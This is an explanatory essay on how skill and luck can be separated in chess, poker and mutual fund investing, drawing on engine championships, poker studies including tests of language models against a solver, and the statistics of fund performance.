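In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the two best engines meet in a final of 100 games. Stockfish has won the title 19 times. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that 81 games were drawn in the 2018–19 final but only 36 in the early 2026 final. Stockfish won the 2026 final by 59 points to 41, equivalent to a lead of about 63 Elo points.

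More lopsided openings probably explain most of the fall in draws, so the fall does not mean that engines now make more mistakes. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) explains that the organisers impose the opening moves and the engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed. If an opening strongly favours White, each engine can win once, giving two decisive games that don't show which engine is better. Winning both games of a pair is much harder. Stockfish did it in the first half of the 2025 final, after Leela ran out of time in one of the games, and My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025) notes that this had not happened in a final for a long time.

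Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, gives a better idea of near-perfect play from the normal starting position. In the 32nd world championship, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum post, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, held before engines were useful, with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

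Chess is almost certainly a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. A perfect player could therefore score little more than 50% against an opponent that almost never errs, although it would score close to 100% against humans. If 90% of games end in draws and the stronger side wins all the others, it scores 55%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 35 points. Jerdee and Newman's model cannot capture this limit because they removed draws from the chess data before fitting it.

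The best human chess players play far below the highest possible level and make mistakes that a stronger opponent could exploit. Results among grandmasters barely show this, because most of their games are draws and the gaps between them are small.

### Cognitive ability and chess skill

Chess skill is modestly linked to general intelligence. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined earlier studies that measured both. They searched nearly 2,300 articles and found 19 usable studies with about 1,800 participants, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

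| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Comprehension and knowledge | 0.22 |
| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visuospatial ability | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill corresponds to about 6% of the variance in skill. Among ranked players, Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14, or about 2% of the variance. They conclude that cognitive ability matters most for young players and at lower levels of skill.

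Restriction of range could explain much of the lower figure. If chess skill varied a little over half as much among ranked players as in a wider group, a correlation of 0.24 would fall to 0.14 even if ability helped everyone equally. Practice may also matter more at higher levels, and the correlations cannot separate the two explanations. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players in cognitive ability, so even the wider group is selective. In *Intelligent People Tend To Be More Skilled in Chess*, an interview about the meta-analysis, the researchers leave open whether intelligence still matters at the very top.

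These weak correlations are almost no guide to how much better than humans it is possible to play. Engines play far better than humans, though a researcher with data only on ranked players might conclude that extra ability brings little benefit in chess. But an engine's advantage comes from training and calculation in one game, so it does not show what a person with much higher general intelligence would achieve.

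### How far chess generalises

Chess suits engines unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a move always has the same effect. An engine can therefore calculate ahead without guessing hidden facts, and it can practise against itself under the conditions of a real game. A company entering a market, by contrast, has incomplete information about its rivals and cannot replay the same launch thousands of times to find the best strategy.

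Chess shows that when people span only a narrow range of skill, their results against each other can hide how much greater skill would help. It cannot show how common this is in other activities, or how much a far more capable AI would gain in them. Better analysis can in principle remove nearly all of a chess player's uncertainty about a position, but in a game partly decided by a shuffled deck, even a perfect player will sometimes lose to a beginner.

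## Skill and chance in poker

In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, shares up to five face-up cards with the others and bets in several rounds. A player wins a hand by holding the best cards at the end or by betting so much that everyone else folds (gives up the hand). The deal is pure luck, but deciding when to bet, how much, and when to fold takes skill.

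Courts disagree about whether skill or chance matters more in poker. A federal judge in New York ruled in 2012 that poker is more a game of skill, while German courts still refer to a 1906 decision that it is a game of chance. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, cite both rulings and propose a test that courts could apply to any game.

### Poker and half-random chess

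The test starts with Elo ratings. Every player begins at zero, and each match changes a player's rating according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

The constant k sets how much ratings change after each result. With a high k, ratings reflect improvement quickly but change too much after lucky wins, so Duersch and colleagues chose the value that predicted results best in each game. The best k was 57 for chess and 4.9 for two-player poker. In a game of pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best k is close to zero and all ratings stay almost equal. The standard deviation of the ratings can therefore serve as a measure of skill in a game.

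To set a benchmark, Duersch and colleagues replaced a random half of all chess results with coin flips and recalculated the ratings. They class a game as mostly skill if its ratings are more spread out than those in this half-random chess.

The chess data cover about 4.25 million games from 2000 to 2016. The poker data cover 191,704 two-player tournaments with an entry fee of $3.50, in which both players start with equal chips and play until one has them all. Each tournament counts as one match, so a match contains many hands. The table includes only players with at least 25 matches.

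| Game | Spread of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed to be ahead with 75% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Half-random chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Two-player poker | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

Duersch and colleagues classify poker as mostly chance because it falls well below the benchmark. They had to replace about three quarters of the chess results with coin flips to get a spread as narrow as poker's.

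This conclusion depends on what counts as a match and on the size of the skill gap. A player who wins 53.3% of single tournaments would win a best-of-seven series about 57% of the time, just enough to pass the benchmark. A player in the top 1% of the poker ratings beats one in the bottom 1% in 66.9% of matches, and needs only about five matches, rather than 105, to have a 75% chance of being ahead.

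Short records also make the spread in ratings look narrower than it is. Poker ratings move by only a few points per match, so a good player's rating is still close to zero after 25 matches. Among players with at least 100 matches, the spread in poker rises to 30.8 and the better player's chance of winning rises to 54.4%. The spread in half-random chess also rises, to 56.8, so poker still fails the test.

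### The effect of similar opponents

Duersch and colleagues also tested how well a player's average past score predicts the next result. That average accounts for only 0.1% of the variance in poker matches, compared with 1.8% in single chess games. Even chess looks almost random by this measure, largely because an average score is not adjusted for the strength of the opponents. A strong chess player who usually meets strong opponents scores about 50%, as does a weak player who usually meets weak ones.

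Ratings take the opponents into account. The paper's prediction errors imply that the ratings of both players explain about 17% of the variance in single chess games and about 1% in poker.

Even with perfect ratings, games between similar players are hard to predict. The average gap between opponents in the chess data is 113 points, which gives the better player an expected score of 66%. If the same players met at random, the average gap would be about 194 points and the expected score 75%, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

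Separate pools of players can distort the ratings. If good players never played bad ones, the best of the bad players would win as often as the best of the good ones and earn a similar rating. Duersch and colleagues note that occasional matches between the pools are enough for the ratings to reflect the difference in skill.

The poker data may have a related problem, because they all come from $3.50 tournaments. Better players tend to move up to higher stakes, so the sample probably leaves out many of them. The spread among all poker players is likely wider than 22.9.

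### The World Series of Poker

The World Series of Poker is a yearly set of tournaments in Las Vegas. Entry fees in 2010 ranged from $1,000 to $50,000. The organisers released complete lists of entrants for the first time that year, so researchers could calculate players' losses as well as their winnings. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, used the lists to follow 32,496 players through 57 tournaments. They classed 720 players as highly skilled, using only information from before the series. These players had appeared in published rankings, had won a World Series tournament before, or were among the top 250 money winners of 2009.

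The skilled players earned a 30.5% return on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. The average player loses money because the venue keeps part of the fees. Without the Main Event, the largest tournament, the skilled players gained 9.8% and everyone else lost 13.8%.

The skilled group made about 140% on its Main Event entries, which brought in almost three quarters of its total profit. The Main Event contributed so much because poker tournaments pay most of the money to very few players. About 90% of entrants get nothing. In one typical tournament, the player in 100th place received $3,000 and the winner received $571,000. The winner of the Main Event received nearly $9 million.

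Returns that depend on so few large prizes are very uncertain. The spread of prizes that Levitt and Miles report implies a standard error of roughly 22 percentage points for the skilled group's 30.5% return. By this rough calculation, the gap between the two groups is only about twice its standard error, though Levitt and Miles call it highly significant.

How often players won any prize is steadier evidence. Skilled players won prizes 12% more often than average. With about one in ten entries paid, they would be expected to win 885 prizes from their 8,850 entries, but they won around 990, which is unlikely to be luck. A previous World Series title was a poor sign of skill, however, since the 311 past winners who entered in 2010 lost 14.3% of their entry fees.

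Levitt and Miles also compared pairs of players, one from each group, who entered the same tournament. The skilled player finished higher in 54.9% of the pairs in which at least one player won a prize. In Major League Baseball, teams that reached the previous year's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that did not. Since baseball is clearly a game of skill, Levitt and Miles suggest that poker might reasonably be called one too.

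They and Duersch and colleagues find edges of similar size but reach opposite conclusions, because one paper compares poker with baseball and the other compares it with chess. Baseball is an easy standard to meet, since the better team wins only about 56% of single games. A baseball game also takes a few hours, while most World Series of Poker tournaments last two or three days.

### Persistence in online poker

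Online poker provides far more data than live tournaments. For *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2014) bought records of 76.9 million hands, with about six players in each, from a year of play at one large site. These were cash games, in which players bet real money on every hand and can leave at any time. Results are usually given in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.

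Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked everyone who played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and followed them for the next six. Players from the top tenth then won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands, and players from the bottom tenth lost 5.9. Both figures leave out the site's commission and give more weight to players with more hands.

When every player counts equally in the average, even the top tenth lost 23 big blinds per 100 hands in the second period. Players who lose early often run out of money and stop, so short records look worse than they should, as they did on FanDuel.

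A simple ranking by win rate also puts too many lucky beginners and reckless players near the top. Potter van Loon and colleagues therefore ranked players a second time by win rate divided by its standard error, so a high position requires a long or steady record. Of the players in the top tenth on this measure, 20.7% were in the top tenth again six months later and 5.4% had fallen to the bottom tenth. Pure chance would put 10% in each. Skill clearly persists, although most players did not stay in the top tenth.

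The same data can make poker look like mostly luck or mostly skill. For individual players, this second measure, together with playing style and other signs of skill, explained 8.1% of the variance in later results. Potter van Loon and colleagues then pooled the players into 100 groups by past performance and treated each group as one player with about a million hands in the second period. For these groups, past performance alone explained 80.1% of the variance.

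They also estimated how many hands it takes for skill to outweigh chance. They set the threshold at a 75% chance that the better player is ahead, which is the chance in a game where a coin toss decides half of all contests and skill decides the rest. For each number of hands, they drew hands at random from the later records of the best and worst 1% of players and compared the totals, repeating this 25,000 times.

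| Hands played | Top 1% ahead of bottom 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,471 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

At one online table, 1,471 hands take about 20 hours. But the threshold rises to 6,512 hands for comparing the top and bottom tenths, and would be even higher for two players of nearly equal skill.

The simulations compare how the two groups did against the site's other players, not against each other. Potter van Loon and colleagues expect that skill would show sooner if the two groups played each other. They also note that the sample leaves out most beginners and that players choose stakes to suit their ability, both of which narrow the range of skill.

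### How professionals make a living

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. With a big blind of $2, that is only $10 per 100 hands, or about $7 an hour at a single online table.

Luck easily hides an edge of this size. The simulations by Potter van Loon and colleagues imply that one player's result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds. A professional who wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would have about a 28% chance of being behind after 10,000 hands, and about a 3% chance after 100,000. Playing 100,000 hands at one table would take about 1,400 hours, so online professionals play several tables at once. The busiest player in the data played about 765,000 hands in a year.

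The commission makes it harder to earn a living from poker. It averaged about 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the top tenth of players won before paying it. Careful players pay less because they put less money into pots, and reward schemes return some of what they do pay. Still, only 32% of all players were ahead after commission.

Professionals can increase their edge by choosing weak opponents. Duersch and colleagues found that the average gap between opponents was 0.66 standard deviations in chess but 1.32 in two-player poker. Chess players mostly meet opponents of similar strength, whereas poker players look for the worst opponent they can find, known as a "fish". Stronger players often use tracking software or buy records of other people's hands to identify them. (One of the three researchers paid for his studies by playing poker.)

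At the average skill gap in the poker data, the better player is expected to win 54.3% of matches. If poker players were as evenly matched as chess players, the figure would be 52.2%. If the site keeps 5% of the entry fees in a two-player tournament, a player has to win 52.6% of matches to break even. A player can therefore make money against weak opponents but lose money at the same skill level against closely matched ones.

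### Poker programs and the ceiling

Computer programs overtook the best human players in the late 2010s. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Hold'em in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, reached a superhuman level in games with more than two players in 2019. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours of computing. A single processor core would take about 1,700 years to do that much.

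The strongest programs approximate an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent in a two-player game can beat on average, even knowing exactly what it is. The program finds one by working through possible hands repeatedly, each time shifting towards the actions that would have done better. The resulting strategy often chooses between actions at random, for instance by sometimes betting with a weak hand, so that opponents cannot infer the cards from the bets.

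The highest average win rate a poker player can achieve depends on the opponent. Against an equilibrium strategy, a player with unlimited skill would only break even on average. Against someone who folds every hand of a two-player game, the most anyone can win is 75 big blinds per 100 hands, because the folding player alternately loses half a big blind and a full one.

Luck makes it slow to measure a poker program's strength. Provost and colleagues note that matches against professionals must last several weeks to give a significant result. Their own tests use AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the score. If a player gets a pair of aces, for example, AIVAT estimates how much better that is than an average deal and subtracts the difference from the player's result. Good and bad deals balance out in the long run, so the correction does not favour either side. AIVAT cuts the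 standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs only a tenth as many hands.

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, and they tested their own program. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. That is about four times the win rate they give for strong professionals, but professionals play against humans, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

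Even a player who wins 20 big blinds per 100 hands on average would often lose a short session through bad luck. If results varied as much as in the online cash games, this player would be behind about 41% of the time after 100 hands, but only about 1% of the time after 10,000 hands.

An equilibrium strategy does not always win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, which breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. A player who noticed that habit could win every round by playing paper. Equilibrium poker does profit from many mistakes, but a program that adapted to individual opponents could win more from weak ones than GTO Wizard, which does not adapt.

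### Language models at the table

In tests up to May 2026, general-purpose language models without specific poker training still lost to the GTO Wizard program, but by much less than earlier models. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands with only a text description of the game. Li and colleagues later tested models that were given detailed rules written by experienced players. For each decision, ordinary software selects the relevant advice and limits the model to reasonable actions.

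| Player | Result against the GTO Wizard program (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 ± 2.1 |

GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much if it had folded every hand. Newer models still make elementary errors. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Rules written by experts more than halved GPT-5.5's losses. Li and colleagues describe their method as free of solvers, which are programs that compute equilibrium strategies, but the experts had themselves learned from solvers.

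These scores probably overstate how well the language models play. Provost and colleagues found that the models' bets reveal too much about their cards. An opponent who adapted could exploit this, but the GTO Wizard program plays the same strategy against everyone.

A smaller study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), also found that language models lost to an equilibrium program but some beat other kinds of programs. It used only 100 games per pairing, so luck could have decided many of the individual results.

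In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play 900,000 hands of two-player poker against each other. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every series of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, about nine times the rate of a strong professional. It presumably won so much because the other models played badly, since even the newer GPT-5.3 lost to the GTO Wizard program.

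Being good at chess did not make a model good at poker. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the ten models at chess but lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands at poker, while GPT-5.2 came only fourth at chess.

Grok 4's results show how much performance can depend on the opponents. It finished third with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, although it had a winning record against only three of the other nine models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that it won by large margins in favourable pairings, especially against GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Against the GTO Wizard program, Grok 4 had done about as badly as a player who folds every hand.

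## Skill and luck in investing

Active investors pick shares in the hope of beating the market, while passive investors hold a slice of everything, usually through an index fund. All investors together own the whole market, and passive investors earn the market's return before costs, so active investors as a group must earn it too. When some active investors beat the market, others must therefore trail it, and after fees and trading costs the group as a whole falls behind. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, call this constraint equilibrium accounting and start from it to test whether the managers of American share funds have any skill.

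The usual measure of a manager's skill is alpha, the average return that a fund earns beyond a passive portfolio of similar shares. Researchers estimate it from monthly returns:

fund return − safe return = α + b × (market return − safe return) + s × size return + h × value return + error

The size return is how much more small companies' shares earned than large companies' shares. The value return is how much more shares with a low price relative to the company's book value earned than shares with a high one. A fund gets no credit for holding small companies while they did well, because anyone could have bought a portfolio of them chosen by a fixed rule. Some versions add a term for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising.

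From 1984 to 2006, money invested in active American share funds earned 0.8% to 1.0% a year less than the passive equivalent after costs. With the funds' expenses added back, Fama and French estimated alpha at between −0.05% and 0.13%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. As a group, the funds charged fees for holding a portfolio very close to the market. However, the average would also be near zero if good managers' gains offset bad managers' losses.

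### Simulating funds without skill

Coin flips can model luck in a baseball season, but fund returns need a different benchmark. In notes on Fama and French's paper, the economist John Cochrane bases one on how much a fund's return varies over time. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of σ, luck alone gives the average returns of equally skilled funds a standard deviation of σ/√T after T months. With a σ of 3% and 100 months, this spread is 0.3% a month, or 3.6% a year, enough to make many ordinary managers look brilliant or hopeless.

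That formula treats funds as independent, but many funds hold the same shares and have their good and bad months together. Fama and French therefore build the chance benchmark from the funds' own returns, using bootstrapping. They estimate each fund's alpha and subtract it from every monthly return, which leaves a set of funds with realistic ups and downs but an alpha of zero. Then they draw 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, apply the same draw to all 3,156 funds, and estimate alpha again. Any alpha in this simulated history is luck. They repeat this 10,000 times.

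Funds with short or erratic records are the most likely to have extreme alphas, so the comparison uses t-statistics, which divide each alpha by its standard error. The table gives the t-statistic at several ranks, from the worst funds to the best.

| Percentile of funds | Simulated, zero alpha | Real, after costs | Real, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −2.50 | −3.87 | −3.07 |
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
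| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, real funds do worse than the simulated ones at nearly every rank. The simulated managers have just enough skill to cover their costs, so most real managers apparently have less. Funds near the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the data, and their managers presumably had excellent reputations. But if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs, luck would have produced even better results at that rank. Only the top 2% or so match the simulation, and they fall slightly short of it once the model includes momentum.

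Fama and French think that some of these top funds are good and others are bad but lucky, and that nobody can tell which are which. They expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well in the future as the top 3% of past winners.

Before expenses, the real results are more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends, so some managers beat the market and others do worse than a passive portfolio. To estimate how much managers differ, Fama and French gave the simulated funds true alphas drawn from a bell curve and varied its width until the extremes matched the real ones. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted best, which means that about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% before expenses and one in forty has more than 2.5%.

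The average standard error of a fund's alpha is 3.4% a year, so skill accounts for roughly 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or 12%, of the variance in alphas over the funds' whole records. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill*, discussing work by Bradford Cornell, similarly reports that about 92% of the variation in performance between funds was noise.

The average fund in the simulations has 112 months of data. At the average standard error, a manager with a true alpha of 2% a year would need about a century of data to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for significance, so a good manager can retire before the record is long enough to show skill. Funds with steadier returns would need less time, but skill would still take far longer to show than in online poker.

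### A more favourable test

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) used a similar method in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* and found more skill. They studied 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine of these should have had an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 did. They estimate that half of the funds with an alpha above 7% had skilled managers and the other half were lucky.

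The skilled managers mostly ran growth funds, which buy shares in companies with fast-rising profits, and the evidence of their skill was stronger before 1990. Kosowski and colleagues estimate that skilled funds added about $1.2 billion a year to their investors' wealth while bad funds destroyed at least $1.5 billion, so investors as a whole did not benefit.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, investigated why the two papers disagree. They ran both methods on artificial data in which they set every fund's skill. When no fund had any skill, a test at the 10% significance level should have falsely detected skill in 10% of trials. On one set of five-year records, the method of Kosowski and colleagues did so in 20% to 29% of trials, depending on the rank of the funds compared. One likely reason is that the method simulates each fund separately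 and ignores the tendency of similar funds to be lucky at the same time.

Fama and French's method errs in the opposite direction. They accept funds with as few as eight months of returns, and a random draw of months can leave a young fund with fewer months than it really had. In Harvey and Liu's example, some draws cut a fund's record from 23 months to 11. Alphas from such short records often have very high t-statistics, so the simulated lucky funds look better than real lucky funds would. This sets too high a standard for detecting skill, and the test can miss funds with true alphas above 10% a year. After correcting for short records, Harvey and Liu find a level of skill between the two earlier results.

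The choice of method matters less in Britain. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied Kosowski and colleagues' method and Fama and French's to British share funds, and the average manager failed to beat the benchmark after fees under both. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to do better than luck under Kosowski and colleagues' method, and all did under Fama and French's, according to the abstract reprinted by The Evidence-Based Investor.

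### How many managers have skill

These simulations test whether any skilled managers exist. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) tried to count them. They sorted funds into three groups by true alpha after costs: unskilled funds with a negative alpha, zero-alpha funds whose managers just earn back their costs, and skilled funds with a positive alpha.

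The count relies on each fund's p-value, which is the probability that a zero-alpha fund would get a result at least as extreme by luck. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of clearly good or bad funds cluster near 0. Nearly all funds with a p-value above 0.5 should therefore be zero-alpha funds, and about as many zero-alpha funds should have p-values below 0.5. If 37.5% of all funds have p-values above 0.5, about 75% of all funds have zero alpha.

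In an illustration by Barras and colleagues, 5.6% of all funds look significantly good at a 10% significance level, but some of these are only lucky. Zero-alpha funds make up 75% of all funds, and 5% of them will look significantly good by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds. Subtracting these leaves just under 2% with real skill.

They applied the method to 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006.

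| Group | After expenses | Before expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| Zero alpha | 75.4% | 85.9% |
| Unskilled | 24.0% | 4.5% |

By this count, most managers who beat the market before expenses work for funds that charge at least as much as the extra return. The share of managers skilled enough to beat the market after expenses fell from 14.4% in early 1990 to nearly zero by 2006, perhaps partly because rival investors had also improved.

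Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that the method classifies far too many funds as having zero alpha. A fund with a modest edge and a short record can easily have a p-value above 0.5, and the method then counts it as a zero-alpha fund. In their simulations, the method misclassified 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year, and 90% of those with plus or minus 1%. Adding more funds does not help, because the problem is the length of each fund's record, and even 200 years of data might not be enough.

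Barras and colleagues had found their method accurate on artificial data, but they gave the good and bad funds alphas of about 3.5% and −3.5%, and 384 months of returns each, more than twice the average in the real data. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also point out a contradiction in the results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have a positive alpha before expenses, but the method finds only about 10%.

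In a reply with the same title, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) replicated the criticism and then extended the data to 2018. With the longer records, the method still misclassified 32% of funds with a sizeable true alpha of 2%, down from 65%. The reply does not resolve the contradiction in the original figures. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, also conclude that existing methods are poor at detecting managers who outperform.

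The 0.6% figure is therefore probably too low, and so is the 24% for unskilled funds. The dispute matters little for the average fund, whose alpha after costs is negative in Fama and French's data however one sorts the individual funds. But it does make it hard to tell whether managers hardly differ or differ by a percentage point or two, which would add up to a lot of money over a working life.

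### Why skilled managers may stop winning

Persistence tests give mixed results for funds. Kosowski and colleagues found that the top tenth of funds continued to do well. Fama and French distrust such tests because ranking funds on a few years of returns mostly ranks them by luck. Another objection comes from a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, in which managers have lasting skill but their investors' returns do not persist.

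In the model, each manager has a fixed ability to beat the market, but costs rise faster than the size of the fund. A manager with a large fund must either buy so many shares that the price rises or invest in weaker ideas. Investors watch returns and put money into funds that seem good. They stop when a fund is so large that they can expect no more from it than from an index fund.

Suppose two managers each charge a 1% fee. On a very small fund, the first would earn an alpha of 3% before fees and the second 5%, but alpha falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion in the fund. If the first fund grows to $2 billion and the second to $4 billion, both have an alpha of 1% before fees and zero after them. Anyone who compared their returns would conclude that the managers were equally skilled, although the second collects $40 million a year in fees and the first $20 million.

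Berk and van Binsbergen (2013) measure skill in dollars in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*. A fund's value added is its alpha before fees multiplied by the money it manages. A manager with an alpha of 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million, while one with an alpha of 10% on $1 million adds $100,000.

Their best example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. His value added rose from less than $1 million a month in his first five years to more than $20 million a month in his last five, as the fund grew from about $40 million to more than $10 billion. Over the same period his alpha fell from 2% a month to 0.2%, so judged by alpha alone he would look like a lucky manager whose returns had gone back to normal.

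The average fund in their data added about $3.2 million a year, and large differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. Investors also put more money into the better funds, as the model predicts. Luck affects value added too, and the same luck adds far more dollars in a huge fund than in a small one. But luck alone is unlikely to explain differences that last a decade.

Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*. For each fund, they estimate skill separately from how much its returns fall as it grows. They find that most funds add value, and that the managers with the best ideas have the most trouble using them on a large scale.

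Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions. It predicts that investors earn an alpha of zero after costs, but in most funds they earn less. It also implies that active investors as a whole beat the market before costs, which equilibrium accounting rules out. Mutual funds could beat it if other people who pick shares, such as private investors, lost to them. The model may therefore be right about where the money goes but overestimate how sensibly investors behave, since many people leave their savings in bad funds for years.

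Barras and colleagues estimate that, among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled in the five years before the inflow and only 2.4% in the five years after it. Berk and Green would expect this fall, but part of it may be unrelated to fund size. Investors chase high returns, so the popular funds include many that had been lucky and whose returns would have fallen anyway.

In the model, a successful fund manager gets more money to invest, and each extra dollar is harder to invest well, whereas a chess player who improves does not have to play a harder game as a result. If the model is right, small differences in percentage returns are weak evidence that managers differ little in skill.

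### Many small bets

An investor can do well with forecasts that are only slightly better than chance, provided there are enough of them. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" expresses this in a formula:

risk-adjusted return = forecast correlation × √(number of independent bets)

The risk-adjusted return, or information ratio, is a year's expected gain over the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that gain. The forecast correlation measures how closely predictions match results, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight. The chance of finishing ahead in the table below is calculated on the assumption that yearly gains follow a bell curve.

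| Forecast correlation | Right about direction | Bets a year | Risk-adjusted return | Chance of beating the benchmark in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 25 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 400 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 0.20 | 56.4% | 25 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 0.02 | 50.6% | 10,000 | 2.0 | 98% |

Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.05 with results explain a quarter of one percent of the variance in single results. An investor who makes 400 bets a year with such forecasts will beat the benchmark in about five years out of six. An investor who makes only 25 bets a year needs a correlation four times as high to do equally well. The same square-root rule makes a basketball favourite safer than a hockey favourite.

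The formula requires the bets to be independent, which is hard to achieve. A fund may hold 400 shares, but if most of them are bets on falling interest rates, it has made closer to one bet than 400. The correction for dependent rounds in Counter-Strike also applies here. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of 0.01, 400 bets are worth only about 80 independent ones, and the risk-adjusted return falls from 1.0 to 0.45. The formula also ignores trading costs, which can easily cancel out an edge of half a percentage point in the chance of being right.

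Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is probably the best-known example of this approach. The fund uses computers to trade many small positions, and its reported returns are far above those of ordinary mutual funds. The firm has kept the fund from growing by paying out profits, and most of the fund's investors are the firm's own staff. Limiting the fund's size fits Berk and Green's idea that even an excellent strategy can profitably invest only a limited amount of money.

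How much Medallion proves is open to dispute. Its detailed record is private, so outside researchers cannot test it as they test mutual funds, and people single it out from thousands of funds because it did so well. Even so, luck seems an unlikely explanation for several decades of success. Medallion is evidence that a few people found a large edge on a limited amount of money, but it does not show that a better version could earn the same percentage on the whole market.

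### Backtests and real trading

A backtest applies a trading rule to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Barras and colleagues backtested their own method by selecting, each year from 1980 to 2006, the funds whose records seemed least likely to be due to luck. The resulting portfolio had an alpha of 1.45% a year. No investor held this portfolio, but the result is still useful because each year's choice used only earlier returns and the rule had a statistical rationale.

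A backtest, which applies a trading rule to past data, can make a worthless rule look profitable. Suppose that a researcher tries 1,000 worthless rules on ten years of data, and that each rule's yearly gain over the benchmark has a standard deviation of 10%. The ten-year averages will have a standard deviation of 3.2%, and the best of the 1,000 will typically show a gain of about 10% a year by luck alone. If the researcher publishes only that rule, readers cannot know about the other 999. Backtests also usually assume that the trades would not have moved prices, which is roughly true for $10,000 but not for $10 billion.

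Tests of AI investors have a further problem, which is that a language model asked to pick shares for 2019 may have read during its training about how those companies did in 2020. Its apparent skill at forecasting can then be partly memory. Hiding company names and dates may reduce the problem, but a detailed set of accounts can be enough to identify a large company. The cleanest test is to let the model trade from today onwards.

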